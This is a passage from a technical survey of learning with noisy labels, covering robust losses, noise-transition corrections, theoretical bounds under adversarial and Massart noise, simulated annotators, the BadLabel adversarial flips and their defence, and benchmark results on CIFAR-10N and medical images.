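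The guarantee for class-dependent noise also requires that each wrong label be less likely than the right one, that no penalty exceed C/(K − 1), and that some model in the family have a clean loss of exactly zero. Ghosh and colleagues call the last condition restrictive, though symmetric losses did well in their experiments without it. They also analyse noise that is spread evenly over the wrong classes at a rate that varies between images. If the lowest possible clean loss is ρ, the model trained on noisy labels can have a clean loss of up to ρ/(1 − Kε_max/(K − 1)), where ε_max is the highest noise rate on any image. With ten classes and a maximum noise rate of 60%, this bound is 3ρ. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making other losses symmetric.

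These theorems compare average losses over unlimited data. On a finite training set, a network that memorizes every noisy label has zero training loss under mean absolute error, so a symmetric loss does not rule out memorization. It also does not help with systematic errors, because the model with the lowest loss on the noisy labels predicts the wrong class for images whose most frequent label is wrong.

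Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, changed the loss to cancel the noise, for two classes and class-dependent errors. Suppose annotators call 30% of trucks "automobile" and 10% of automobiles "truck". Write ℓ(truck) and ℓ(automobile) for the penalties that a prediction would get under each label. The corrected penalties are

- for an image labelled "truck": [0.9 ℓ(truck) − 0.3 ℓ(automobile)] / 0.6
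- for an image labelled "automobile": [0.7 ℓ(automobile) − 0.1 ℓ(truck)] / 0.6

where 0.6 is 1 − 0.3 − 0.1. A real truck gets the first penalty 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and the average is exactly ℓ(truck). The same works for automobiles, so with enough data, minimizing the corrected loss is as good as minimizing the clean one. The drawback is that dividing by 0.6 magnifies chance variation. As the two error rates approach a total of 100%, the divisor approaches zero and the amount of data needed grows without limit.

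Natarajan and colleagues' second method moves the decision threshold. With these error rates, images that are equally likely to be trucks or automobiles get the label "truck" only 40% of the time, so the classifier should answer "truck" whenever the probability of that label exceeds 40%.

Both methods need the error rates, or at least a way to tune them. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes this requirement as the bottleneck in practice. If 45% of the labels on some type of image are "truck", the rates above imply that 58% of the images are trucks, whereas with no noise only 45% are. We cannot tell which is right from the labels alone. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) argues that this problem is general when the noise does not depend on the item. One way to solve it is to find anchor points, items that certainly belong to a class,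 because the error rates can be estimated from their noisy labels.

Human labels don't fit another assumption well, that error rates are the same for every image in a class. In the earlier toy problem of sharp and blurred vehicles, annotators mistook trucks for automobiles 27% of the time on average, but 52% when the image was blurred. Correcting the labels on blurred trucks with the class averages gives "truck" a probability of about 44%, so the answer is still "automobile". For sharp trucks, the same correction gives an impossible probability of about 156%.

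Anchor points do not solve this problem. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, construct two situations that include anchor points for both classes and an ambiguous type of image. In one, 62.5% of the ambiguous images are trucks and annotators mislabel a fifth of those trucks. In the other, the same figures apply to automobiles. Annotators label half of the ambiguous images "truck" in both situations, so the learner cannot tell which situation it is in, however much data it has.

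From this they derive a minimum extra error of ρ/16 in the worst case, where ρ is a limit on the sum of the two classes' error rates on any image. They also show that, with plentiful data, training on the noisy labels as they are has an extra error of at most 3ρ, and conclude that more sophisticated methods are unnecessary without further assumptions. But the two bounds differ by a factor of 48 (2.5% and 120% at ρ = 0.4), which leaves a lot of room for a better method.

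### When an opponent places the errors

A similar argument sets a limit for adversarial label noise. Suppose an opponent may change a share r of all labels, and two candidate rules differ on a share 2r of the inputs. For example, the opponent may change 5% of all labels, and 10% of the images are blurred vehicles, which rule A labels as trucks and rule B as automobiles. If A is correct, the opponent relabels half of the blurred vehicles as automobiles, and if B is correct, the opponent relabels half as trucks. The training data contains the same even mix of labels in both cases, so a learner cannot determine from it which rule is correct.

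Whatever the learner answers for a blurred vehicle, it is wrong under at least one of the two rules. Its error rates under A and B therefore add up to at least 2r, so at least one of them is r or more, however much data the learner has. A learner that follows the majority can be wrong on nearly 2r of the inputs, because an opponent can flip slightly more than half of the labels in a slightly smaller region.

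Stronger opponents can change the items too. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) distinguishes a "malicious" opponent, who gets a random chance to replace each example, from a "nasty" one, who sees the whole dataset before choosing what to corrupt. Under either opponent, the error essentially cannot fall below the noise rate. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) states that the best achievable error under nasty noise is proportional to the share of corrupted examples.

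The lower bound has little bearing on a worst-case label set, which contains only errors that people made. At 40% noise, the bound would apply only if two plausible rules differed on 80% of the images and the errors were placed to hide which rule is correct. It is hard to think of two such rules for photographs of everyday objects.

### Massart noise, between random and adversarial

Under Massart noise, also called bounded noise, each item has its own error rate η(x), which cannot exceed a limit η below 50%. Researchers usually study it with two classes. Equivalently, an opponent gains control of each label with probability η and may flip it or leave it alone. The opponent can choose which items are noisy but cannot make the wrong label more frequent than the correct one on any item. With enough data and unlimited computing time, a learner can therefore get arbitrarily close to the correct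 rule.

The difficulty is computing time, which theorists have studied mainly for halfspaces (linear classifiers that split the inputs with a flat boundary). The table shows what they know about methods that run in polynomial time, meaning no faster growth than a fixed power of the problem's size, when the inputs can follow any distribution.

| Noise | Who chooses the errors | What efficient methods can achieve |
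|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance, at the same rate everywhere | Close to the best possible error |
| Massart | An opponent, up to a rate η below 50% on each item | An error just above η |
| Adversarial | An opponent, on any items within a total budget | Even beating random guessing is intractable |

The Massart result comes from *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019). Before that paper, no known efficient algorithm was guaranteed to reach even 49% error with 1% Massart noise.

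1. Fit a linear classifier with a convex loss, a bowl-shaped penalty that is easy to minimize.
2. Find a distance from the boundary beyond which the classifier's error on the noisy labels is close to η or lower.
3. Keep its answers for the items beyond that distance.
4. Repeat the process on the remaining items.

The repetition is essential because minimizing one convex loss over all the data can leave a linear classifier no better than guessing, even if a wide gap separates the two classes, as Diakonikolas and colleagues prove. A suitable convex loss does work when the noise is random.

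The error of η is measured on noisy labels, and it can be far from the best possible. Suppose annotators err 40% of the time on a tenth of the images and never on the rest. The correct rule disagrees with only 4% of the labels, but the algorithm is guaranteed only to get its error down to about 40%. Efficient methods probably cannot guarantee much better. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) calls the evidence for this strong. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) reports that the limit applies to a broad class of algorithms that use only averages over the data, even when the average noise is very small.

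These negative results are for the worst-case distribution of inputs. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, efficient methods can get close to the best possible error. Photographs fit neither case, so we can't tell from the theory how hard Massart noise is on real images.

Human labels violate the Massart condition on any image that most annotators get wrong. Worst-of-three selection can also produce a label set that violates it once η is above the 20.6% tipping point, even if each annotator's own labels satisfy it.

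### Annotators as a set of possible distributions

*Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) treats each annotator as a plausible source of labels, rather than assuming a single true label. Each annotator is described by the probability that they give each label to each image. The "credal set" contains all the annotators and every mixture of them in fixed proportions. A classifier trained on labels from one member of the set may later be scored against any other.

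When the images stay the same, the extra error this can cause is at most the largest distance between two annotators, called the robustness radius. If annotators always give the same answer to the same image, the distance between two of them is the share of images on which they disagree. For example, if the three pairs among three annotators disagree on 12%, 18% and 20% of images, the radius is 20%. Other robust methods require the user to choose the radius, but here it can be estimated from the labels without knowing which are correct. Venkatesh and colleagues calculate that, for ten annotators, about 375 images are enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

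For some credal sets, provably no method can keep the extra error below half the radius. The reasoning is similar to that for the opponent, because a classifier that agrees with one of two annotators on a disputed image must disagree with the other.

If annotators answer partly at random, the disagreement rate is only an upper limit on the radius. Two people who each make random errors on 20% of two-class items disagree 32% of the time, but their labels follow the same distribution, so the true distance is zero. Venkatesh and colleagues give 32% as the exact radius in this case, which seems right only if each person's answers are treated as fixed.

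The estimate also assumes that every annotator labels every image and that their answers are independent given the image. Crowdsourced labels rarely meet these assumptions. In CIFAR-10N, the roughly 279,000 pairs of workers have an average of only about 0.5 images in common. Venkatesh and colleagues tested the theory only on synthetic data.

One proposed training method minimizes the loss on whichever annotator the classifier currently fits worst. This would protect a specialist who notices something the others miss, but it could also give the most weight to a careless annotator whose labels are unpredictable.

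The radius can be small even when the labels are wrong. If every annotator calls the blurred trucks automobiles, they agree, so the radius is zero. The guarantee also does not cover worst-case label sets. Suppose three annotators each mislabel a different 20% of the images. Any mixture of them in fixed proportions is wrong on 20% of labels, but the worst-of-three set is wrong on 60%, so it lies outside the credal set.

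## Experiments with simulated annotators and deliberately chosen label flips

The theory depends on how often each annotator errs on each kind of image, which is hard to measure for real people. In a simulation, the experimenter sets these error rates and can test how a training method performs under them.

To simulate an annotator, the experimenter chooses an annotator confusion matrix. For each image, they find the row for its clean label and draw a label at random with the probabilities in that row. If the truck row has 0.7 under "truck" and 0.3 under "automobile", about 30% of the trucks are labeled "automobile". A blurred truck is as likely to be mislabeled as a sharp one, so each simulated annotator produces class-dependent noise.

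Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, used three kinds of simulated crowd.

- Hammer-spammers give the right label with probability p and otherwise pick a class at random. Their errors are symmetric noise.
- Pairwise flippers give the right label with probability p and otherwise always give the same wrong class. The experimenter draws that wrong class separately for each true class, so a flipper who calls trucks "frog" need not call frogs "truck".
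- A mixed pool combines annotators with different faults. The pool for CIFAR-10 had four: a hammer-spammer, one who mixed up similar classes such as cats and dogs, one who confused neighbouring classes, and one who had attached the class names to the wrong objects. Together they were right 45% of the time.

### Recovering the annotators from their labels

Tanno and colleagues trained a network to predict the true class while estimating a confusion matrix for each annotator. Multiplying the network's predicted probabilities by an annotator's matrix gives a prediction of that annotator's label, and training fits this prediction to the labels the annotator gave.

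A good fit to the labels does not show whether the errors come from the annotator or the network. Suppose an annotator labels 30% of trucks "automobile". Two explanations predict the same labels. The network may give these images a probability near 1 of being trucks, while the annotator's confusion matrix records a 30% error rate. Or the network may give every truck a 30% probability of being an automobile, while the matrix describes an annotator who makes no errors.

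Tanno and colleagues chose between such explanations by adding a penalty on the trace of each matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries). Among explanations that fit the labels, the penalty favours the one with the least reliable annotators.

They proved that this finds the true matrices under certain conditions. If the fit is perfect, an annotator's real chance of calling a truck "truck" is a weighted average of their estimated chances of saying "truck" for each class the network might predict. The proof assumes that the largest of these estimates is the one for trucks, and an average can't exceed its largest term, so the estimated diagonal can't be smaller than the real one. The two are equal only if the network makes no errors.

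That assumption must hold for the average of the annotators' matrices, which means that annotators must, on average, give each label to its own class more often than to any other class. One hopeless annotator does no harm as long as the others outweigh them.

Tanno and colleagues' MNIST simulation with five pairwise flippers shows when this fails. If two of the five call trucks "automobile" whenever they are wrong, trucks get that label with an average probability of 2(1 − p)/5. This exceeds p, the rate for real automobiles, once p falls below 2/7, or about 29%. In the simulation, the condition held when the flippers were right 30% of the time but failed at 25%, where every method's accuracy dropped steeply. Annotators who are wrong 70% of the time can therefore still be useful if few of them make the same mistake.

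The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the mixed pool. The two EM methods are older and alternate between guessing the true labels and re-estimating how reliable the annotators are.

| Method | All four label every image | One annotator per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (on the majority vote where there are four labels) | 52.3% | 36.0% |
| One confusion matrix shared by all annotators | 68.8% | 59.9% |
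| Generalized EM | 70.5% | 53.4% |
| Model-bootstrapped EM | 73.3% | 56.0% |
| Separate matrices, no trace penalty | 80.3% | 76.3% |
| Separate matrices with trace penalty | 81.2% | 77.7% |

Most of the gain comes from giving each annotator a separate matrix. The penalty adds only about one point here, although it helped more on MNIST when the noise was heavy. Separate matrices are especially useful for the annotator who uses the wrong class names. Once the network has learned that someone consistently labels trucks "frog", those labels are as informative as correct ones.

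This test favoured the method, because the simulated labels came from exactly the process the method assumes. In that process, annotators err independently of each other, and all images of a class are equally hard to label. Tanno and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators disagree mostly about difficult cases.

They also tried the method on heart ultrasound images that six sonographers and two non-experts had sorted into six views. The estimated matrices separated the experts from the non-experts. But they took clean labels only from images on which the three most experienced sonographers agreed, which probably left out many of the hardest images.

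### BadLabel: flips that the training loss does not reveal

Many methods for noisy labels rely on networks fitting correct labels first, so wrong labels have a higher training loss for a while. DivideMix, for example, fits two bell curves to the losses and treats the items that fit the lower-loss curve as correctly labelled. It discards the labels of the other items but still trains on their images.

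In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) designed adversarial label noise to defeat this. They trained a network on clean labels, recorded how badly each wrong label fitted each image during training, and assigned the worst-fitting wrong labels until they reached a chosen noise rate. These flips form clusters and tend to fall on clear images, far from the boundary between classes, whereas human annotators tend to err on ambiguous ones.

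The clusters probably explain why the flips are so effective. A wrong label that a network trained on clean data gives a very low probability is still easy to learn if many similar images have it. With 40% BadLabel noise on CIFAR-10, the wrong labels had lower losses than the right ones after five epochs, and the two loss distributions later became almost indistinguishable. A method that keeps the items with low losses may therefore keep wrong labels and discard right ones.

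Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary training and 11 robust methods, all with the same 18-layer network. Each cell below gives CIFAR-10 test accuracy, averaged over the last ten epochs, first under symmetric noise and then under BadLabel noise at the same rate.

| Method | Approach | 20% noise | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 82.6 → 75.3 | 64.8 → 55.7 | 41.4 → 35.7 | 17.2 → 13.4 |
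| Co-teaching | Two networks pick low-loss items for each other | 89.0 → 79.5 | 84.7 → 55.5 | 58.0 → 13.0 | 21.1 → 4.2 |
| T-Revision | Estimates the transition matrix | 89.6 → 75.7 | 86.6 → 55.0 | 76.9 → 34.0 | 60.5 → 13.2 |
| RoG | Fits a separate classifier to the network's features | 87.5 → 85.9 | 74.8 → 64.2 | 52.4 → 35.9 | 16.0 → 8.6 |
| DivideMix | Splits items by loss | 96.0 → 82.1 | 94.7 → 57.7 | 94.6 → 16.2 | 81.6 → 6.1 |
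| AdaCorr | Corrects labels during training | 90.5 → 74.7 | 86.8 → 54.9 | 80.7 → 34.7 | 35.7 → 11.9 |
| Peer Loss | Changes the loss | 90.7 → 74.0 | 86.9 → 53.7 | 78.8 → 34.4 | 61.4 → 14.7 |
| ELR | Holds the network to its early predictions | 89.4 → 81.9 | 87.8 → 56.5 | 85.7 → 30.5 | 46.7 → 8.7 |
| Negative LS | Adjusts the target probabilities | 87.3 → 74.0 | 84.2 → 52.5 | 75.1 → 26.7 | 43.5 → 3.2 |
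| PGDF | Selects and relabels items | 96.4 → 80.0 | 96.0 → 56.3 | 94.8 → 30.1 | 79.8 → 4.6 |
| ProMix | Selects as many clean items as it can | 97.3 → 94.6 | 96.9 → 44.1 | 90.7 → 21.3 | 52.3 → 7.9 |
| SOP | Models the error in each label | 96.1 → 82.6 | 95.5 → 61.9 | 94.7 → 36.5 | 89.8 → 8.6 |

Under 60% symmetric noise, all 11 robust methods beat ordinary training, several by more than 50 points. Under 60% BadLabel noise, only RoG and SOP beat ordinary training, each by less than a point, and DivideMix falls to less than half its accuracy. Under 80% BadLabel noise, eight of the 11 score below the 10% expected from guessing, so they have learned wrong answers that carry over to new images.

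Early stopping hardly helps either. Under 40% symmetric noise, ordinary training reaches 79.9% accuracy at its best epoch and ends at 64.8%. Under BadLabel noise at the same rate, it peaks at 58.8% and ends at 55.7%. Its peaks at the four BadLabel noise rates are 76.8%, 58.8%, 39.6% and 17.8%, each a little below the share of correct labels. We would expect roughly this pattern if the network learned the wrong class for whole clusters of images.

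Flips chosen using one kind of network also damage networks of a different design. With a 40-layer network of a different design, DivideMix ended at 52.4% accuracy under 40% BadLabel noise. On CIFAR-100, DivideMix reached 74.7% under 40% symmetric noise but only 40.9% under BadLabel at the same rate. MNIST is a partial exception, because 40% artificial instance-dependent noise already lowered DivideMix to 68.2%, and BadLabel only lowered it further to 62.0%.

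### The proposed defence

The wrong labels have low losses early on, but Zhang and colleagues noticed that they are more sensitive to small changes. Their defence, Robust DivideMix, uses this sensitivity to make a first guess at which labels are correct.

1. Train two networks on the noisy labels for a few epochs.
2. Shift every label slightly in the direction that raises its loss. The losses of the wrong labels rise more, so they end up above those of the right ones.
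3. Split the items by their new losses. Treat the low-loss group as correctly labelled and discard the labels of the rest.
4. Train each network on the split made by the other.
5. In each later epoch, split the items again by their ordinary losses, but accept the new split only if the two-curve fit settles quickly. A slow fit suggests that there are not really two groups.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the shift in step 2 adds weight to each class in proportion to −log u, where u is the network's probability for that class, so the shift is largest for classes with probabilities near zero. Wrong labels may be more sensitive because the network has fitted them first and already assigns higher probabilities to its predictions for those images.

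Robust DivideMix's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.8% with 20% BadLabel noise, 86.0% with 40%, 73.3% with 60% and 25.2% with 80%. At 40% noise, it was 28 points more accurate than DivideMix. Removing the label shift at that noise rate lowered its best accuracy from 86.7% to 60.2%. Skipping the check in step 5 and accepting every new split lowered it to 53.5%, so the check matters at least as much as the label shift.

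Zhang and colleagues describe the defence as the most accurate method at every noise rate, but in their own results ProMix did better on CIFAR-10 at 20% noise (94.6%), and RoG did better on CIFAR-100 at 20% (70.6% against 64.5%) and 40% (58.6% against 45.3%). The defence has a clear lead only at higher rates. It also loses some accuracy on ordinary noise, reaching 61.0% under 80% symmetric noise, compared with 81.6% for DivideMix.

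A more serious problem is that the size of the label shift has to suit the noise. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.2 for ordinary noise on CIFAR-10, and to 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0 for the four rates of BadLabel. At 60% BadLabel noise, the best accuracy was 76.5% with a shift of 1.0 but only 50.5% with 0.8, below the 68.0% they got with no shift. Someone who assumed a noise rate of 40% would have chosen 0.8 and lost 26 percentage points of accuracy. In practice, people rarely know the noise rate, let alone whether an opponent chose the errors. The results are evidence that a defence is possible, but they are not a good guide to the accuracy a user should expect.

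They do not contradict the lower bound for adversarial noise, because BadLabel's flips evidently leave some trace of the right answer.

### Errors in labels from a language model

BadLabel changes which images have wrong labels. A simpler experiment picks the items at random and changes only which wrong label they get. Khan and Misri (2026) did this in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, using text that a language model had written and labelled.

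Their classifier, Laya, takes a message and a question with fixed options, such as which department should handle a complaint, and gives each option a probability. A language model wrote each message to match a given answer. The same model then answered the question from the message alone, and Khan and Misri kept only the messages for which its answer matched the given one. This left 2,818 training items and 1,065 test items.

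For the noise sweep, they replaced a share of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. Under symmetric noise, the replacement could be any other option. Under confusable-pair noise, it was always the wrong option to which models trained on the original labels gave the highest probability.

| Noise in the training labels | Test accuracy | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% | |
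| Symmetric, 10% | 86.7% | −0.2 |
| Symmetric, 20% | 83.5% | −3.4 |
| Symmetric, 40% | 78.1% | −8.7 |
| Confusable pair, 20% | 79.4% | −7.4 |

At a 20% noise rate, confusable-pair noise reduced performance more than twice as much as symmetric noise did. Khan and Misri estimate that all 2,818 items with 20% symmetric noise were as useful as about 1,100 clean ones, while the same number with confusable-pair noise were as useful as about 455. Noise did more harm when there was less data, and 20% symmetric noise lowered performance by 5.6 points with half the items. A simple classifier that counts words and letter sequences lost 35.1 points under 40% confusable-pair noise and 19.5 under 40% symmetric noise.

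To see how many of the original labels might be wrong, Khan and Misri had a language model from another family label the test items, giving it only the message and the options. Its label differed from the original on 37 items, or 3.5%. They estimate that noise at this rate would lower accuracy by 0.1 points if it were symmetric and by 1.3 points if it were between confusable pairs.

Both figures are interpolations, since nobody trained a model with 3.5% noise. They come from straight lines between the clean result and the nearest noisy one:

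- symmetric: 0.2 × 3.5/10 = 0.07 points
- confusable pair: 7.4 × 3.5/20 = 1.3 points

Each result with noisy labels comes from a single training run. The 95% interval for the symmetric estimate runs from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 0.5, and the interval for confusable pairs runs from a loss of 1.6 points to 0.9. These intervals are valid only if the loss changes linearly with the noise rate, but the symmetric results show almost no loss at 10% noise and a clear loss at 20%. If confusable-pair noise also does little harm at low rates, the estimated loss of 1.3 points is too high. The 3.5% figure is also uncertain, because the second model may have been wrong on some of the 37 items and both models may share other mistakes.

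Which estimate is more relevant depends on what kind of mistakes language models make. Of the 37 disagreements, 33 were on questions with named options, and in 18 of these the second model chose the confusable partner. Random choices would have matched about nine times (27%). However, Khan and Misri had identified the partners using the same test items. When they identified them without the 33 disputed items, the matches fell to 11, only slightly more than chance.

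The comparison also changes two things at once. Confusable-pair noise sends all of a class's errors to a single option, and the model already tends to confuse that option with the class. Khan and Misri did not test a fixed but randomly chosen partner for each class, which would have separated the two effects.

### Errors that follow a network's confusions in medical images

In medicine, annotators might plausibly mislabel an image by confusing neighbouring grades of a disease, and they might also confuse lesions that look alike. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, tried to imitate such mistakes in photographs of skin lesions, retina photographs graded for diabetic damage, and patches of prostate tissue. They trained a standard 50-layer network on each dataset and chose the wrong labels based on which classes the network confused.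 The network's mistakes may differ from those doctors make.

Li and colleagues weight each wrong class by the exponential of its entry in the network's confusion matrix, so how closely the errors follow the network's confusions depends on whether the entries are rates or counts. With rates, a class confused 30% of the time gets a weight of 1.35 and one never confused gets 1, so the noise is close to symmetric. With counts, nearly all the errors go to the most confused class.

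Li and colleagues tested how well different methods find mislabelled images. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled images that are flagged. Flagging every image would score 57.1% at 40% noise. Each cell below gives the score at 40% noise, first for symmetric noise and then for noise that follows the network's confusions.

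| Method | Skin lesions | Retinas | Prostate tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix's split by loss | 64.8 → 48.9 | 58.9 → 56.5 | 71.1 → 67.9 |
| CORES, which filters by loss | 76.7 → 62.5 | 69.2 → 36.2 | 73.4 → 63.1 |
| AUM, which tracks the lead of the given label over the others | 77.7 → 64.5 | 69.2 → 60.6 | 75.3 → 76.1 |
| SEI, the proposed method | 80.1 → 75.0 | 71.3 → 68.4 | 83.1 → 82.0 |

The confusion-based noise is harder to detect in all but one of these comparisons. With this noise, DivideMix's split is worse than flagging everything for both skin lesions and retinas. The size of some drops suggests that the noise was far from symmetric.

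The signed entropy integral (SEI) measures how uncertain the network is about an image in each epoch. It adds this uncertainty to a running total when the network's prediction matches the given label and subtracts it when they differ, so mislabelled images tend to end with low totals. SEI needs the network's predictions to differ from the wrong labels for much of training, so it would probably do badly on BadLabel, where the network learns the wrong labels first.

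Li and colleagues also tested on chest X-rays from CheXpert, using labels derived from radiology reports and treating the majority vote of five radiologists as the clean labels. SEI and AUM scored highest, at 83.6% and 80.3%. This test is better evidence about clinical labels than the simulations, although errors in labels derived from reports may differ from those a doctor makes when labelling the images directly.

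### From simulated errors to human ones

Simulation makes it easier to identify causes because the experimenter can change the label errors and keep everything else the same. On CIFAR-10, DivideMix had about 95% accuracy with 40% symmetric noise and about 58% with 40% BadLabel noise, so the choice of flips must account for the difference. Repeating an experiment at several noise rates also shows how much accuracy falls as errors become more common.

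Neither kind of result shows whether people make such errors. Zhang and colleagues also ran DivideMix on CIFAR-10N's worst-case label set, which has almost the same noise rate, and it reached 92.6%. Their defence against BadLabel reached 92.7%, so it brought almost no benefit there. By this measure, even the worst of three human labels is much closer to symmetric noise than to BadLabel.

Symmetric noise isn't a full substitute for human labels either, since Wei and colleagues found that networks memorize human errors more readily than artificial ones.

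## How methods that see one label per image perform on the worst human labels

Most methods for noisy labels take a single label per image, with no record of who gave it. On CIFAR-10N's worst-case label set, they get 50,000 labels, 40.21% of them wrong, and have only the images to help identify the errors. The methods fall into four main families, and each makes an assumption that fits worst-case human labels poorly.

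### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

Forward T, a method from 2017, keeps every label and changes what the network has to match.

1. Train an ordinary network on the noisy labels.
2. For each class, find the images that this network assigns to the class most confidently, and use its probabilities for them as that class's row of the transition matrix.
3. Train a network to predict the true class. Multiply its probabilities by the matrix to get a predicted probability for each noisy label.
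4. Compute the loss by comparing that prediction with the noisy label.

Suppose annotators call 30% of trucks "automobile" and 10% of automobiles "truck", and the network is 99% sure that an image shows a truck. The predicted probability of the label "automobile" is then 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.306. If the annotator chose "automobile", the penalty is −log 0.306 = 1.18, compared with −log 0.01 = 4.61 in ordinary training, so the wrong label has much less influence.

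The network still has some incentive to memorize the label, because predicting "automobile" with certainty would lower the penalty to −log 0.9 = 0.11. A network large enough to treat each image separately therefore does best by memorizing. This probably explains why Englesson and colleagues found no benefit from Forward T at the end of training on the worst-case labels, where it had 58.91% test accuracy and ordinary training had 59.01%.

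Forward T also assumes that one matrix describes every image in a class. In the toy problem of sharp and blurred vehicles, worst-of-three selection labels about 47% of all trucks "automobile", but 88% of the blurred ones. Automobiles themselves get the label "automobile" only 51% of the time on average, so no mixture of the two classes can exceed 51%. The closest fit to 88% is therefore to classify the blurred truck as an automobile.

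### Training on the labels with the lowest loss

Co-teaching, from 2018, uses two networks to choose which labels to trust.

1. Start two networks with different random weights.
2. In each small batch, rank the images by their loss under each network.
3. Train each network only on the images that had the lowest losses under the other.
4. Over the first epochs, reduce the share of images used from 100% to roughly the share of labels thought to be correct, which is about 60% for the worst-case set.

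A single network that selects its own training images tends to reinforce its own mistakes. Two networks make somewhat different mistakes, so each can partly correct the other's.

Co-teaching assumes that wrong labels have higher losses than right ones. But a blurred truck labelled "automobile" may have a low loss from the start, while a correctly labelled deer in an odd pose has a high one, so Co-teaching would keep the truck and drop the deer.

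Dropping hard images can lower test accuracy even when nearly all the selected labels are correct. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) compares three ways of selecting training images from CIFAR-10 with artificial label noise. Selection by low loss left only 0.05% wrong labels in the chosen subset but gave the lowest test accuracy, 77.4%. The other two methods left 0.1% and 7.2% wrong labels and reached 79.7% and 81.9% accuracy, respectively. A network evidently needs some of the harder images, even if a few wrong labels come with them.

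### Holding the network to its early predictions

Early-learning regularization (ELR; Liu et al., 2020) keeps all the images and penalizes the network for departing from its earlier predictions. It stores a running average of the network's predictions for each image. To measure agreement between this average and the current prediction, it multiplies their two probabilities for each class and sums the products. It then adds a multiple of log(1 − agreement) to the loss, which rewards high agreement.

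Suppose a truck has the wrong label "automobile", but the running average for it is 0.9 "truck" and 0.1 "automobile". If the current prediction is the same, the agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the network switched to 0.1 "truck" and 0.9 "automobile", the agreement would fall to 0.18. With a multiplier of 3, switching would raise the extra term by 4.55 and lower the ordinary loss by only 2.20, so the total loss is lower if the network stays with "truck".

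This helps only if the early prediction was right. If almost all blurred trucks are labeled "automobile", the network may predict "automobile" for them from the first epochs, and ELR then makes the mistake harder to undo.

### Splitting the data and discarding suspect labels

In DivideMix, the split by loss described earlier is only one part of the method.

1. Train two networks in the ordinary way for a few epochs.
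2. Split the images by their losses under each network, and use that split to train the other one.
3. Keep the labels of the low-loss images, adjusted towards the network's own prediction where the label looks doubtful.
4. Replace the other labels with the average of both networks' predictions for several slightly altered copies of the image.
5. Train on blends of two images with their labels blended in the same proportion, a technique called mixup.

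Steps 4 and 5 come from semi-supervised learning, which trains on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled items. The split works best when right and wrong labels form two distinct groups by loss. Many human errors on ambiguous images have losses between those of the two groups, which makes the groups harder to separate.

Progressive early stopping (PES) splits the images differently, based on the observation that wrong labels harm the later layers of a network more than the earlier ones. After ordinary training, it freezes the early layers and retrains the later ones for a shorter time. It then keeps the labels that match the network's predictions and treats the other images as unlabelled. Like ELR, it is weak against wrong labels that the network has already learned to predict, because it keeps them.

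Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2022) argue in *ProMix* that earlier methods discard too many correct labels. Their method, which they apply to CIFAR-10N, starts with a cautious selection of labels and then expands it.

1. Train two networks in the ordinary way for 10 epochs.
2. For each of the ten labels, keep the 2,500 images with the lowest losses.
3. Add any other image whose label matches a prediction made with at least 99% confidence.
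4. Treat the rest as unlabelled. The main output layer guesses their classes but learns only from the selected labels, and a separate output layer learns from the guesses. This makes it harder for the network to confirm its own mistakes.
5. Adjust the guesses and the loss to counteract a preference for easy classes.
6. In the last 250 epochs, also relabel images for which both networks give the same class a probability of at least 99%.
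7. At test time, combine the predictions of the two networks.

Xiao and colleagues removed some of these parts to see how much each contributes. The full method reaches 96.34% on the worst-case set, and 95.57% without the relabelling in step 6. Dropping the unlabelled images as well lowers accuracy only to 95.18%, so most of the accuracy comes from choosing the right labels to keep. Leaving out step 2 lowers accuracy much more, to 74.09%, because confident predictions alone select too few images to learn from.

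Step 2 also needs enough correct labels in every class. The method keeps 2,500 labels per class, and the average class in the worst-case set has only about 2,990 correct ones. People mislabel some classes more than others, and if a class has fewer than 2,500 correct labels, the selection must include wrong ones.

*XMix* (2026) lists two broader weaknesses of selection methods: they need the noise level for tuning, and they tend to select unevenly across classes because some classes are easier to learn. ProMix addresses the unevenness but still uses the noise level, keeping 70% of the average class size at 20% symmetric noise and 10% at 90% noise.

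### The 2021 benchmark

Wei and colleagues tested about 20 methods when they published CIFAR-10N. Nearly all used a 34-layer network (ResNet-34), trained for 100 epochs, and every result is an average of five runs. The table includes generalized cross-entropy (GCE), a loss that lies between cross-entropy and mean absolute error and so limits the penalty for disagreeing with a label. ELR+ adds a second network and mixup to ELR. The artificial labels have the same transition matrix as the worst-case human labels, and the last column is the accuracy with artificial labels minus the accuracy with human labels.

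| Method | Aggregate labels | Worst-case labels | Artificial version of the worst-case labels | Cost of human errors, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.77% | 77.69% | 86.69% | 9.00 |
| Forward T | 88.24% | 79.79% | 86.87% | 7.08 |
| GCE | 87.85% | 80.66% | 87.12% | 6.46 |
| Co-teaching | 91.20% | 83.83% | 85.74% | 1.91 |
| ELR | 92.38% | 83.58% | 81.94% | −1.64 |
| ELR+ | 94.83% | 91.09% | 87.38% | −3.71 |
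| DivideMix | 95.01% | 92.56% | 93.55% | 0.99 |
| PES | 94.66% | 92.68% | not tested | |

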